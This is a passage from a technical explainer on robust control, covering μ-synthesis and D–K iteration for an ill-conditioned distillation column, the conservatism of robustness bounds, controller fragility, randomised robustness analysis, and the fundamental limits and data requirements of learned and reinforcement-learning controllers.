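A controller that does not compensate for the plant's weak direction avoids the large, nearly cancelling flows. Skogestad and colleagues tried two separate loops of equal gain, one from the top composition to the reflux and one from the bottom composition to the boilup. The flow errors hardly affected the response, but disturbances decayed with a time constant of 0.21 minutes in the plant's strong direction and 30 minutes in the weak one. This controller fails even on the exact model, where its performance value is 1.50. Two more elaborate single-loop controllers,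 with six adjustable parameters in total, lowered the robust performance value from 1.70 to 1.34.

Reducing the gain of the inverse controller does not help enough either. At the best gain, a fifth of the original, μ is still 3.29. A good controller has to compensate for the plant's directions to some extent, and finding the right amount requires a search over all controllers.

No direct method finds the controller with the lowest μ. Designers instead use D–K iteration, named after the scaling D and the controller K, to reduce the upper bound on μ. *Two-Degree-of-Freedom Controller Design for an Ill-Conditioned Distillation Process Using μ-Synthesis* (Lundström, Skogestad and Doyle, 1999) describes the steps roughly as follows.

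1. Choose a starting D, usually the identity matrix.
2. Hold D fixed and find the controller K that minimises the H-infinity norm of DMD⁻¹.
3. Stop if the norm is low enough or has ceased to fall.
4. Hold K fixed and, at each of a list of frequencies, find the D that makes DMD⁻¹ smallest.
5. Fit a stable transfer function to these values of D and return to step 2.

The first pass is an ordinary H-infinity design, which treats the errors and the performance demand as one full block. Step 4 then rescales the signals so that combinations the structure rules out have less weight, and the next controller no longer has to guard against them. Each of the two minimisations can be solved reliably on its own, but alternating between them may not reach the best controller.

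The open-source package dkpy, in dkpy's *Examples*, runs the iteration on the textbook version of this column. The peak of μ is 1.179 for the first H-infinity controller and then 1.027, 1.020 and 1.014 after successive refits of D. Nearly all the improvement comes from the first refit. The early software of Skogestad and colleagues reached 1.06 with a controller of six internal states:

| Controller | Performance on the model | Stability with errors | Performance with errors |
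|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 0.50 | 0.53 | 5.78 |
| Inverse, gain cut to a fifth | 0.50 | 0.20 | 3.29 |
| Two separate loops | 1.50 | 1.39 | 1.70 |
| From D–K iteration | 0.79 | 0.72 | 1.06 |

At low frequencies the last controller has a condition number of only 2.1, compared with 141.7 for the inverse controller, so it compensates only slightly for the plant's directions. It also gives up some nominal performance, scoring 0.79 on the exact model compared with 0.50 for the inverse controller. No controller can get below 0.50 with these weights, because S tends to 1 at high frequencies, where W₁ is 0.5.

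Lundström and colleagues report a later design that lowered the value from 1.06 to 0.978, so a controller that meets the specification exists. Another design, which handled changes of target separately from measurements, reached 0.926 if the performance requirement covers only the response to targets.

Lundström and colleagues then tested a controller with μ below 1 on columns with a one-minute delay in each flow, and sensitivity exceeded its limit at frequencies near 2 radians per minute. The error weight covered delays of only about 0.9 minutes, so these columns were just outside the set. In the worst simulation, a step of 1 in the target for one product also moved the other product by 1.05. The sensitivity limit does not separately bound this interaction, so an engineer who wants to limit it has to include it in the weights.

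D–K iteration also tends to produce complicated controllers. Each K has as many states as the plant and the weights together, plus twice the number of states in D. NASA's *Robust Synthesis With DK Iteration* (2025) applies the method to a model of a manufacturing process with five coupled channels and imprecise actuators. The plant model has no states, yet the final controller has 80. The lecture then reduces the controller to five states with little change in the response.

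A second example in the lecture is a rocket that bends in flight. Its unstable pole is at 1 rad/s and its first bending mode is at 6.13 rad/s, with the bending frequency uncertain by about 3%. An H-infinity controller designed without that uncertainty cancels the bending mode, and an error of only 0.76 times the stated size can destabilise it. A controller from D–K iteration tolerates 2.48 times the stated error, and its peak sensitivity rises only from 1.915 to about 1.925 over the stated set. But a classical design, whose gain falls off above 2 rad/s, tolerates almost 16 times the stated error. Mu-synthesis optimises performance within the specified uncertainty set, and extra robustness outside that set does not improve the objective.

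### Putting the errors in the right place

The value of μ depends heavily on how the engineer describes the errors. For the inverse controller, it fell from 5.78 to 0.96 when Skogestad and colleagues moved errors of the same size from the column's inputs to its outputs, as if the composition readings were wrong instead of the flows. Errors at the outputs do not pass through the inverse and then the plant, which together would magnify them.

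The four gains in the column model are also uncertain because they vary greatly with operating conditions. If each gain could vary independently, errors of 0.7% could make the two equations proportional, and no controller could then adjust the two products separately. This does not happen in a real column because its gains vary together. Skogestad and colleagues therefore represented the variation with a single unknown that affects all four gains in a fixed pattern. When they added variations of 35% in this form to the flow errors, μ for their D–K controller rose only from 1.06 to 1.24.

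Uncertainty of 35% in the two time constants had a similar effect on that controller, raising μ to 1.29. For the inverse controller, the stability value rose from 0.53 to 4.77, so even stability was no longer guaranteed. Skogestad and colleagues advise engineers to represent errors where they physically occur but to combine them where possible, because with a long list of separate errors, the worst case is a combination that may never occur.

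### Choosing different flows

The inverse controller failed because the column responds strongly to the difference between two large flows, each with its own error. Skogestad and colleagues removed the problem by letting the controller set that difference directly. In the new arrangement it adjusts the boilup and the distillate, which is the flow of product leaving at the top. A separate level controller sets the reflux to whatever remains, namely the boilup minus the distillate. The column itself is the same, but the equations become

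top = (−0.878 × distillate + 0.014 × boilup)/(75s + 1)
bottom = (−1.082 × distillate − 0.014 × boilup)/(75s + 1).

Raising the top composition by 1 now takes a cut of 0.51 in the distillate and a rise of 39.4 in the boilup. With the same errors of +20% and −20%, the flows change by −0.61 and 31.5, and the compositions move toward 0.98 and 0.22, compared with 14.8 and 17.3 with the old flows. The 20% error in the distillate is small in absolute terms, and the larger error in the boilup is in a direction to which the column hardly responds.

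An inverse controller with its original gain now has a μ of 0.97, so it meets the specification at full speed and keeps the lowest possible value of 0.50 on the exact model. Reducing its gain to 0.13 lowers μ to 0.63, so the errors and the demand could both be almost 60% more severe before the controller fails the specification. The controller with a μ of 0.978 for the old flows has a margin of only about 2%. D–K iteration cannot prove that 0.978 is the minimum for those flows, but years of better software lowered μ by much less than this one change to the plant did. Two simple separate loops also come close to passing, with a μ of 1.14.

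This result depends on the structure of Δ. If Δ allowed leaks between the two flow commands, μ for the inverse controller at full speed would be about 4.1 instead of 0.97, because part of the large boilup command could then reach the distillate. An H-infinity test allows such leaks, so it would reject a controller that works.

The condition number does not distinguish the two arrangements well, since it is still 70.8 with the new flows. Skogestad and colleagues recommend another quick check, the relative gain array, which multiplies each of the plant's gains by the corresponding entry in the transposed inverse of the gain matrix. Large entries are a sign that independent input errors will spoil the performance of an inverse controller. The first entry is 35.1 for reflux and boilup and 0.45 for distillate and boilup. An engineer can calculate both values before designing any controller.

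The new arrangement relies on the level controller to adjust the reflux at once. In a real column this adjustment lags, and Skogestad and colleagues left that lag out of their model. In *Mu-Optimal LV-Control of Distillation Columns*, Skogestad and Lundström (1990) studied seven example columns and found that separate loops acting on the old flows, reflux and boilup, can also give acceptable robust performance if the delays in measuring the compositions are not too long.

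## How much of the price comes from the proof rather than the system?

Conservatism is a loss that the engineer can recover without changing the plant. It may come from an uncertainty set that is too large, like the one that allowed for leaks between the distillation column's flows. It may also come from the bounds that engineers use because computers cannot find the exact stability limit for large problems. A third source is the requirement that a guarantee hold for every plant in the set, including combinations of errors that almost never occur. But if the engineer shrinks the set too far, the proof remains valid but doesn't cover some errors that the real system will have.

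### Errors that cannot occur

Recht (2026), in *Structured Uncertainties*, uses a two-by-two matrix to show how large the loss can be. His numbers fit a system of two loops whose complementary sensitivity T, at steady state, has rows (½, 250) and (0, ½). A relative error Δ in the plant brings the system to the edge of instability when det(I + ΔT) = 0.

If each loop has only an error in its own gain, δ₁ or δ₂, this determinant is (1 + δ₁/2)(1 + δ₂/2), which cannot reach zero until one of the errors reaches 200%. If instead a fraction ε of the first signal leaks into the second loop, the determinant is 1 + 250ε, and a leak of 0.4% with its sign reversed makes it zero. A leak of any size from the second signal into the first loop leaves the determinant at 1. For separate gain errors, μ is therefore ½, while the largest singular value is about 250. If the loops cannot leak, using the singular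 value instead of μ understates the tolerance by a factor of about 500.

On a real aircraft the difference was much smaller. Burken (1992), in *Flight-Determined Stability Analysis of Multiple-Input-Multiple-Output Control Systems*, examined the roll and yaw controls of the X-29, whose ailerons and rudder share several sensors. A ground computer sent sine waves of falling frequency to the ailerons for about 45 seconds, and then to the rudder, because the pilot could not excite the two independently. From the recorded commands Burken computed the smallest singular value of I + L, the multi-loop counterpart of the distance |1 + L|. Its minimum was 0.72, at 8 rad/s. According to the paper's chart, both gains could rise together by a factor of 3.8 or fall to 0.58 of their design values, or both phases could shift by 41 degrees, without loss of stability.

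Burken's model of the aircraft predicted a minimum of 0.65 without the scaling matrix D and close to 0.72 with it. The lower figure allows the gains to rise by at most a factor of 2.7 and the phases to shift by at most 35 degrees. Ignoring structure therefore understated the model's distance to instability by about a tenth. Burken did not scale the flight data, so they do not confirm this result. The error was small because the best D gave the two channels weights of the same order of magnitude, whereas Recht's matrix needs weights that differ by a factor of thousands.

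An engineer can check beforehand how much a structured analysis could help by comparing the smallest singular value of I + L with the magnitude of its smallest eigenvalue. Scaling does not change the eigenvalues, and the smallest singular value can never exceed that magnitude. If the two are already close, a structured analysis can improve little on an unstructured one.

### Bounds in place of exact values

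Calculating μ exactly is NP-hard, so no known method can do it for every problem in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Braatz, Young and colleagues proved this in *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation* (1994) for problems in which some or all of the errors are real numbers, such as an uncertain mass. They started from a problem already known to be hard, maximizing a quadratic function over a box when the function curves up in some directions and down in others. They treated each variable's range as an uncertain parameter and the function's value as the performance of the loop, so any exact method for μ would also solve the quadratic problem. They add that approximate methods may still work well on typical cases.

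Even approximating μ is hard in the worst case. Fu (1997), in *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable*, proved that with real-valued errors it is NP-hard to decide whether μ is zero, that is, whether the loop stays stable under errors of any size. Suppose a fast algorithm always produced an upper bound within a factor of a million of μ. That bound would be zero exactly when μ is zero, so the algorithm would also solve this NP-hard problem. The same argument applies to any other factor, even one that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

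Complex errors, which can shift a signal's phase as well as its size, are more tractable. Calculating μ exactly is still NP-hard, but Fu cites a proof that the upper bound from D exceeds μ by at most a factor proportional to the matrix's size. *Bounded Real Lemma and structured singular value versus diagonal scaling* (2014) notes that fixing the number of blocks does not in general limit the gap between the bound and μ.

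The bound is exact for up to three full complex blocks. *Five-Full-Block Structured Singular Values of Real Matrices Equal Their Upper Bounds* (Troeng, 2020) extends this to five when M is real and gives a counterexample with six. In a feedback loop, M is real at zero frequency but usually complex elsewhere, so three remains the practical limit. Troeng also gives a complex matrix with four blocks, essentially a classic example by Morton and Doyle, for which the bound is 1. The exact μ of that matrix is 0.90, so the loop tolerates errors 11% larger than the bound guarantees.

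Treating a real parameter as complex makes the problem easier but adds conservatism. If T is 5j at some frequency, a complex error of size 0.2 can make 1 + δT zero, but no real error can. If the error is kept real, μ may jump at a single frequency, and a program that checks a list of frequencies can miss the jump and report too large a margin. MathWorks, the maker of Matlab, offers an algorithm that finds the peak despite such jumps. It also suggests adding a small amount of uncertain dynamics to each real parameter to smooth out the jumps, which makes the calculation more reliable but slightly more conservative.

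### When D–K iteration stops too early

Designing a controller adds a second source of error, because D–K iteration may not find the controller with the lowest bound. *Model-Free μ-Synthesis* (Keivan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) revisits an example Doyle published in 1985. The controller is a single number Q, the scaling is a single number d, and the task is to minimise the largest singular value of the matrix with rows (−1, d) and (Q/d, 1).

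For a fixed d, the first row has length √(1 + d²), so the singular value is at least that, and setting Q = d² achieves it. For a fixed positive Q, the best choice is d = √Q. Each step therefore leads to a point on the curve Q = d², where neither step changes Q or d any further. Starting from Q = 72, the iteration sets d to 8.49 and stops with a bound of 8.54. The true optimum is 1, which the bound approaches as Q and d shrink to zero together.

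Keivan and colleagues changed Q and d at the same time. Their algorithm tries a small random change and its opposite, compares the two bounds, and moves towards the lower one. It reached the optimum on Doyle's example. They also compared it with Matlab's D–K program on larger, randomly generated systems. The new algorithm's bound was 16% lower for a system with 10 states and 13% lower for one with 20, but 14% higher for one with 30, so neither method is reliably better.

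*dkpy* (2025) presents D–K iteration as a heuristic. *Some analysable instances of mu-synthesis* (2012) describes μ-synthesis as "something of a disappointment", because no known algorithm came with a proof of convergence and engineers had largely turned to other approaches. A poor value of μ may therefore reflect the plant, a loose bound or a search that stopped early, and an engineer cannot tell which from the value alone.

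### What does it cost to allow no failures?

Roberto Tempo, Giuseppe Calafiore and Fabrizio Dabbene are among the control theorists who developed randomised robustness analysis, which replaces certainty with a small, stated risk. The engineer fixes the controller, draws plants at random from the uncertainty set and tests each one. If more than a fraction ε of the plants fail, a random plant passes with probability below 1 − ε, and N independent plants all pass with probability below (1 − ε)^N. To keep that probability below δ, the engineer needs

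N ≥ ln(1/δ)/ln(1/(1 − ε)).

For ε = 1% and δ = one in a million, N is 1,375. Reducing δ to one in a trillion doubles the number of samples, while reducing ε to 0.1% multiplies it by ten. N does not depend on the number of uncertain parameters, whereas testing every combination of extreme values takes about a million tests for 20 parameters and could still miss the worst case, which may not lie at an extreme.

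The first-order plant from the opening section, which is stable whenever the controller gain exceeds the growth rate a, shows how much gain a guarantee can require. If a is the sum of ten independent errors, each equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, only a gain above 10 ensures stability in every case.

| Controller gain | Plants that fail, independent errors | Chance of passing 1,375 tests | Plants that fail if all ten errors are equal |
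|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 0.99% | about 1 in a million | 29% |
| 6.6 | 0.006% | 93% | 17% |
| just above 10 | none | 100% | none |

A gain of 4.2 meets the 1% target but would almost certainly fail the test, because a controller has to do much better than the target to get through 1,375 samples without a failure. A gain of 6.6 usually passes. With that gain, sensor noise enters the plant over a range of frequencies about a third narrower than with a gain of 10.

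The saving depends on the assumed distribution of the errors. If the ten errors have a common cause, such as temperature, and always take the same value, the controller with a gain of 6.6 fails on 17% of plants. An engineer who sampled the errors independently would have done the calculation correctly, but for the wrong population. The result also gives no protection against an adversary, who needs to find only one failing combination, such as all ten errors set to 1.

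### Sets that are too small

A proof can also leave out errors that matter in practice. Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, took controllers from the literature, designed by H2, H-infinity, μ and related methods, and perturbed the controllers' own coefficients. Extremely small changes made some loops unstable. The uncertainty sets had covered errors in the plant but not in the controller, which can also have errors, for example when a computer rounds its coefficients.

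A year later, in *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Makila, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998), Makila objected that the problem was already well known and could be solved with a different optimisation criterion or implementation, and that the examples were poorly chosen. Keel and Bhattacharyya disagreed on every point.

Moreira and Basilio (2007), in *Fragility problem revisited*, recalculated the examples. One was a μ-synthesis controller for a magnetic suspension, which by Keel and Bhattacharyya's measure could tolerate a change of only 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ percent. Keel and Bhattacharyya had divided the smallest destabilising change by the length of the whole vector of coefficients. Those coefficients range up to 8 × 10¹⁷, but the destabilising change was almost entirely a cut of 1,179, or 80%, in a coefficient of 1,468. When Moreira and Basilio let every coefficient vary by the same percentage,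 the loop tolerated 6.58%. The fragility measure was itself conservative because it ignored the structure of the errors.

Another example was fragile by either measure. The plant, (s − 1)/(s² − s − 2), has an unstable pole at 2 and a right half-plane zero at 1, so by the bound given earlier no linear controller can bring its peak sensitivity below 3. The controller was designed only to maximise the factor by which the loop gain could rise without making the loop unstable, and it achieved 3.5. The loop became unstable if the gain fell by 0.08% or the phase shifted by 0.17 degrees. A numerical error in the design caused part of this fragility, but the corrected controller still tolerated changes of only 0.14% in its coefficients.

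Moreira and Basilio minimised the peak sensitivity (Ms) instead. Their controller tolerated gains from 0.75 to 1.50 times the design value, a phase error of 19 degrees and changes of 14% in its coefficients. An Ms of 3 guarantees these gain and phase tolerances, so the remaining weakness comes from the plant. Their results support Makila's view that a better criterion removes the fragility in these examples. Keel and Bhattacharyya's warning still applies to the original design, which protected the loop against a rise in gain but not a fall.

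Rounding can also reduce performance without causing instability. *Maximizing the Closed Loop Asymptotic Decay Rate for the Two-Mass-Spring Control Problem* derives a controller that places every closed-loop pole at −0.7746, which gives the fastest decay possible with a controller of that order. Coinciding poles are very sensitive to small changes, so rounding the coefficients to five significant digits scatters them. The slowest pole then decays at a rate of 0.6622, about 15% below the optimum.

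Engineers can include such errors in the design from the start. In *Fragility Analysis of Data-Driven Feedback Gains*, Li, Shakouri and Camlibel (2025) study controllers computed directly from recorded data to stabilise every plant consistent with that data. A stabilising gain for a single known plant always tolerates some error in its value. For a set of plants, that tolerance can shrink to zero, but only if the data leave the set unbounded, so that some plants in it respond arbitrarily strongly to a tiny change in the controller. Li and colleagues give a test for this case and a method for finding the gain with the largest tolerance they can prove.

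## Do controllers learned from data escape these limits?

Bode proved his integral for linear controllers, but a version of it holds for any controller that reacts only to what has already happened, including a neural network trained by trial and error. Training also doesn't always find a robust controller within that limit. On Doyle's counterexample, ordinary training ends close to the fragile LQG design.

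### Bode's law for any causal controller

Bode's proof needs S, and a nonlinear controller has no transfer function from which to compute it. Martins, Dahleh and Doyle (2007), in *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information*, used entropy instead, the measure of unpredictability in information theory. They work in discrete time, where a pole λ is the factor by which a mode of the uncontrolled plant grows at each step, so a pole is unstable if |λ| is above 1. The disturbance d adds itself to the controller's command u, and the sum e = u + d drives the plant. The entropy rate h(d) is the average uncertainty, in bits, about the next value of d given all the earlier ones. For any controller that keeps the variance of the plant's state bounded,

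h(e) − h(d) ≥ Σ log₂|λ|,

where the sum runs over the unstable poles.

The proof has two steps. First, the command u can depend only on the past, so once the past is known, e is d shifted by a known amount. A shift does not change uncertainty, so e is at least as unpredictable as d. Second, the unstable modes amplify the controller's uncertainty about the plant's initial state, so stabilizing them requires e to carry information about that state at a rate of at least log₂|λ| bits per step for each mode. This information adds to the entropy of e.

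The proof allows the controller to be nonlinear, change with time or learn while it runs. It assumes that the plant is linear and responds after a delay of at least one step, that the controller does not know the plant's initial state exactly, and that the disturbance is independent of that state. The first step of the proof does not require the plant to be linear.

If e settles into a statistical steady state, the result can also be written in terms of frequency. The square root of the ratio of e's power spectrum to d's replaces |S|. For Gaussian disturbances, the average of the logarithm of this square root over all frequencies is at least Σ log₂|λ|. The square root equals |S| in a linear loop, but with a nonlinear controller it also depends on the disturbance. Bode's equation also becomes an inequality, so a nonlinear controller can do worse than the linear limit but not better.

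In the plant x(k+1) = 2x(k) + e(k), the error x doubles at each step if uncorrected, and e is the control input u plus a disturbance, here Gaussian white noise of variance 1. The sum is one bit, and for a Gaussian signal one bit means a doubled standard deviation, so the variance of e is at least 4. The linear controller u = −1.5x achieves this minimum and gives x a variance of 1.33. The controller u = −2x reduces the variance of x to 1, the lowest possible, but raises that of e to 5. Training can pick a point on this trade-off, but it cannot bring the variance of e below 4.

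Fang and Zhu (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, state that such bounds cover learning-based controllers. They extend the bounds from the variance of e to other measures, including its largest possible value. With Gaussian disturbances, a linear controller cannot reach any of these bounds except the one on variance, because it makes e Gaussian and reaching the others requires a different distribution. A nonlinear controller may therefore have an advantage where the worst deviation matters most. If the plant is also nonlinear, their bound has no term for unstable poles and depends only on how unpredictable the disturbance is.

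### What is a good forecast worth?

A driver who sees a bump ahead can prepare for it. Martins and colleagues model such advance information as a message about the disturbance that reaches the controller through a channel with a capacity of C bits per step. The right-hand side of the inequality then becomes

Σ log₂|λ| − C.

Suppose the message is the disturbance plus Gaussian noise, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 3. The capacity is then ½ log₂(1 + 3) = 1 bit. The controller can halve the standard deviation of the disturbance by subtracting its best estimate of it. For the plant that doubles at each step, this exactly offsets the penalty from the instability. Raising the capacity to two bits requires a ratio of 15. Martins and colleagues show that a controller can reach the new bound with a Gaussian channel, provided that some stable linear controller stabilises the plant. Their bound does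 not depend on how far ahead the warning comes, so the true limit may be stricter when the warning is short.

Forecasting from past data does not count as advance information in this sense, because h(d) already assumes full knowledge of the past. It can still be very valuable. Suppose the plant is stable and each disturbance is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise of variance 1. A controller that cancels the predictable part reduces the variance from 5.26 to 1, leaving only the fresh noise. The average of the logarithm is still zero, as the law requires. The controller shrinks constant disturbances to a tenth and enlarges the fastest ones by a factor of 1.9, but the enlargement does little harm because this disturbance has very little power at high frequencies.

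The same forecast does harm if the pattern of disturbances changes. If each disturbance becomes −0.9 times the previous one plus noise, the controller raises the variance from 5.26 without control to 18.1. An agent that predicts well from experience can thus amplify disturbances at frequencies where they used to be weak. To lower the total amplification, it needs a new source of information, such as a camera pointed at the road.

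The link from the sensors to the controller can also carry only a limited number of bits per step. Martins and Dahleh (2011), in *Fundamental Limitations of Performance in the Presence of Finite Capacity Feedback*, prove that stabilising the plant uses some of this capacity, leaving only the rest for suppressing disturbances. With three bits per step, the doubling plant needs one to stay stable, which leaves at most two for suppressing disturbances.

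### Reinforcement learning on Doyle's example

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out a controller, called a policy, and adjusts it to increase a numerical reward. If the reward is the negative of the LQG cost and the policy receives only noisy measurements, the best policy is the LQG controller. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used this fact to test whether learned controllers have the fragility that Doyle found.

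They converted Doyle's plant to time steps of 0.1 seconds, with q and σ both at 1,000. The policy was a linear controller with two internal states and four adjustable numbers, and its form included no information about the plant. The program started from 30,000 random settings, took 100 steps to improve each one and kept the best result.

| Controller | Average cost | Stable range of actuator gain | Phase margin |
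|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal LQG | 137,300 | 0.980 to 1.0007 | 0.07° |
| Best learned policy | 148,800 | 0.963 to 1.011 | 0.33° |

The learned policy's cost is 8.3% above the optimum, and an actuator 1.1% stronger than expected makes it unstable. It is slightly less fragile than the LQG controller only because training stopped before reaching the optimum. Further training on the same reward would reduce this margin. A larger network would not help, since no nonlinear controller achieves a lower value of this cost than LQG.

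The second plant resembles a flexible aircraft, with a slow rigid motion at 1 rad/s and a lightly damped vibration at 10 rad/s. The optimal controller tolerates gain changes of only about 0.9%. In 25 training runs with a simpler policy, the costs were 4% to 18% above the optimum, and the tolerated gain changes ranged from 1.3% to 31%. Robust and fragile policies earn similar rewards on this plant, so whether training produces a robust one depends partly on luck.

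Training with stronger disturbances makes the margins smaller on Doyle's plant. Venkataraman and Seiler instead multiplied the command by 1 + δ during training, with δ drawn at random between −b and b. They tried values of b up to 0.4, repeating the training 20 times per value on Doyle's plant and 25 times on the aircraft. On both plants, increasing b increased the margin but worsened performance on the nominal model. The designer can use b to trade nominal performance for margin, much as loop transfer recovery uses fictitious noise at the actuator.

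This early demonstration used two small linear plants. It also left out the noise that real learning gets from estimating rewards and their gradients from trials, because the program calculated both exactly from the model.

### Randomising the plant during training

Robotics engineers use the same idea, which they call domain randomisation, when they train a policy in a simulator whose friction, masses and delays change from run to run. Gravell, Mohajerin Esfahani and Summers (2019) supplied some theory for this in *Learning Robust Controllers for Linear Quadratic Systems with Multiplicative Noise*. They proved that gradient methods still find the best controller for a linear plant whose coefficients vary at random at every step, when every state is measured.

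They also show that a loop that remains stable under random errors is guaranteed to remain stable under constant errors up to a certain size. Suppose a loop multiplies its error by a + δ at each step, where δ is random with variance α. If the error still dies out on average, the loop tolerates any constant change in a of up to √(a² + α) − |a|. For a = 0.5 and α = 0.24, this guarantees stability for changes of up to 0.2, although the loop actually tolerates changes of up to 0.5. The guarantee approaches the true value only as α approaches 0.75, the limit of the noise the loop can tolerate. The noise also slows learning, because the program must take smaller steps and use more and longer trials.

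In the doubling plant, the controller itself gives up gain when the actuator is unpredictable. If the actuator's gain varies at random around 1 at every step, with variance β, the constant controller gain that minimises the variance of x is k = 2/(1 + β), which falls as β grows.

| Random variation of actuator gain (standard deviation) | k | Variance of x on the nominal model | Stable range of actuator gain |
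|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 to 1.50 |
| 32% | 1.82 | 1.03 | 0.55 to 1.65 |
| 39% | 1.73 | 1.08 | 0.58 to 1.73 |
| 55% | 1.54 | 1.27 | 0.65 to 1.95 |

A little randomisation reduces performance only slightly, as did the first steps towards a worst-case guarantee in H-infinity design. But the upper end of the stable range is three times the lower end in every row, because the plant fixes that ratio for all constant gains, so randomisation only moves the range. At 39% randomisation, the loop tolerates the gain rising or falling by the same factor. More randomisation worsens performance and reduces the tolerance for a weak actuator. Beyond 58%, no constant gain keeps the variance finite. Randomisation could improve the margins much more on Doyle's plant, because the original margins there were so far below what the plant allows.

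The designer also has to choose a distribution for the simulator's settings. In *Reticulating Splines*, Recht (2026) asks what it would mean to sample a surface's coefficient of friction, and which distribution would be right. One answer is to search for the simulator settings on which the policy does worst, which turns the problem back into a game against an adversary. Recht also warns that sampling each error independently can miss dangerous combinations.

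A more detailed simulator does not always help, either. Recht mentions a study of autonomous driving in which a crude model with a low sampling rate did as well as a more accurate one. A model has to be accurate in the respects that matter once the loop is closed, and engineers usually cannot tell in advance which those are.

Another line of work keeps the worst-case objective and changes the learning method. The LQR cost tends to infinity as the loop approaches instability, which creates a natural barrier for gradient steps. The cost in a robust design can stay finite up to the edge of the acceptable region, so an ordinary step may cross that edge. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2021) presents methods that provably preserve a level of robustness throughout training and need only a finite number of trials. The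 proofs cover linear plants over a fixed period of time.

### Accuracy against robustness in perception

Many learned controllers estimate the plant's state from camera images. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti proved in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (2020) that an estimator tuned for the highest accuracy on its training data becomes more sensitive to changes in the sensor's noise.

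In a one-state example of the mechanism, an object drifts at random, with steps of variance 1, and a camera reports its position with an error variance of 0.1 in clear weather and 10 in fog. A Kalman filter corrects its estimate by a fixed fraction of the difference between the reported and predicted positions.

| Filter tuned on | Fraction | Error variance in clear weather | Error variance in fog |
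|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 0.92 | 1.09 | 9.46 |
| Equal mixture | 0.36 | 1.73 | 3.88 |
| Fog | 0.27 | 2.16 | 3.70 |

Training on the mixture makes the estimate 58% less accurate in clear weather and 59% more accurate in fog. This trade-off arises because the filter uses the same fraction in both conditions. A filter that detected fog from the scatter of its readings could switch between 0.92 and 0.27, and would have the best value in each column except for mistakes while the weather changed. A richer class of estimators can therefore avoid much of the loss.

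### Building the guarantee into the network

Designers can also restrict the network so that every setting of its weights gives a stable loop. One simple way to do this for a stable linear plant is to run the nominal model alongside the plant and feed the network only the difference between the measured and predicted outputs. If the model is exact, that difference is the disturbance alone, whatever the network does, so no feedback reaches the network and any network with a bounded response leaves the loop stable.

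If the model is wrong, the difference also depends on the network's own commands. By the small-gain theorem, the loop remains stable if the network's largest amplification times the size of the model error is below 1. Suppose the nominal plant passes slow commands through unchanged and the error may be as large as 2. The network's amplification must then stay below 0.5, so even on the nominal model it can cancel at most half of a slow disturbance. The architecture makes the guarantee automatic, but a larger uncertainty set still reduces how much of a disturbance the network can cancel.

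For nonlinear plants, designers more often train a controller first and check it afterwards. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) pairs a neural controller with a second network that acts as a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must fall along every path of the closed loop. An SMT solver then checks this condition over a whole region of states. Including the actuator's limits in the check makes it much slower, and penalising violations during training interferes with learning the stability condition. The paper instead passes the controller's output through the tanh function, which keeps it between −1 and 1, and rescales it to the actuator's range. This guarantees that the command respects the limits, but the solver must still verify stability.

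### How much data does a hard plant need?

A learned controller faces a further difficulty that a designer with a model does not. Consider two plants, x(k+1) = ax(k) + bu(k) and x(k+1) = ax(k) − bu(k), with a above 1. Ziemann, Tsiamis and colleagues (2022) point out in *How are policy gradient methods affected by the limits of control?* that no linear feedback controller stabilises both. A learner can find out which plant it has by trying a command and seeing which way the plant moves, but this becomes difficult when the command has little visible effect.

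Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, built this difficulty into a chain. The command moves only the last state, which moves the one before it, and so on up to the first, which does not settle on its own. Each link passes on a fraction μ of the signal, and the sign of the final link is unknown. The controller needs that sign to stabilise the first state, but the signal arriving there has shrunk by a factor of μ at every link. For chains of κ states, they prove that any method with a failure probability of at most δ needs

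N ≥ ½ (1/μ)^(2κ−2) ((1 − μ)/μ)² ln(1/(3δ))

samples if the commands have an average energy of 1. For μ = 0.5 and δ = 5%, that is 243 samples for five states, about 249,000 for ten and 260 billion for twenty.

Stronger commands reduce the number of samples needed, since the requirement depends only on the product of samples and energy. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (2021) had earlier shown that identifying a plant can also require either exponentially many samples or exponentially strong commands. Both results describe worst cases. Tsiamis and colleagues also prove that the required data grows at most exponentially with κ, the number of steps a command needs to reach every state. A large plant with many actuators can have a small κ and be easy to learn.

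In their chain, random noise disturbs only the first state, so the data reveal little about the links. They left open whether noise in every state would remove the problem. *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems* (2023) shows that it would not. Its example plants can be easy to identify under such noise but still need exponentially many samples to stabilise. This is because plants with very similar coefficients may have no stabilising gain in common, so even a small remaining error in the model is too large.

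Collecting data from an unstable plant is also dangerous. *On the Sample Complexity of Stabilizing LTI Systems on a Single Trajectory* (2022) notes that methods which first identify the whole plant need samples in proportion to its number of state variables, and the state grows exponentially while they collect them. An error that doubles at each step is about a million times larger after 20 samples. The paper starts from the idea that stable modes need no learning, so a method can concentrate on the few unstable ones.

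Even after a learner has found a stabilising controller, improving it can be hard. Policy-gradient methods estimate from trials how the cost would change with each controller gain, then take a small step downhill. Ziemann and colleagues proved lower bounds on the error of that estimate for any method with a given amount of data. They compare a plant with coefficients A and B to one with A − ΔK and B + Δ, where K is the current controller's gain. Since

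(A − ΔK) + (B + Δ)K = A + BK,

the two plants behave identically as long as that controller is running, but their gradients differ. The learner can tell them apart only by departing from the controller. Recht gives the same identity as the reason why engineers cannot fully identify a robot whose low-level controllers must stay on for safety.

The bound grows without limit as the best closed loop approaches the edge of stability, or as the actuator's effect on an unstable mode approaches zero. In simulations of a one-state plant, two different estimators became very noisy as b, the actuator's effect on the state, approached zero. With noisy sensors, the bound depends on the product of the actuator's effect on the state and the state's effect on the measurement. Rescaling the state does not change this product, because it increases one factor by the same proportion as it decreases the other.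 These weaknesses, poor controllability and poor observability, also increased the sacrifice needed for robustness in Lee and colleagues' bounds for known plants.

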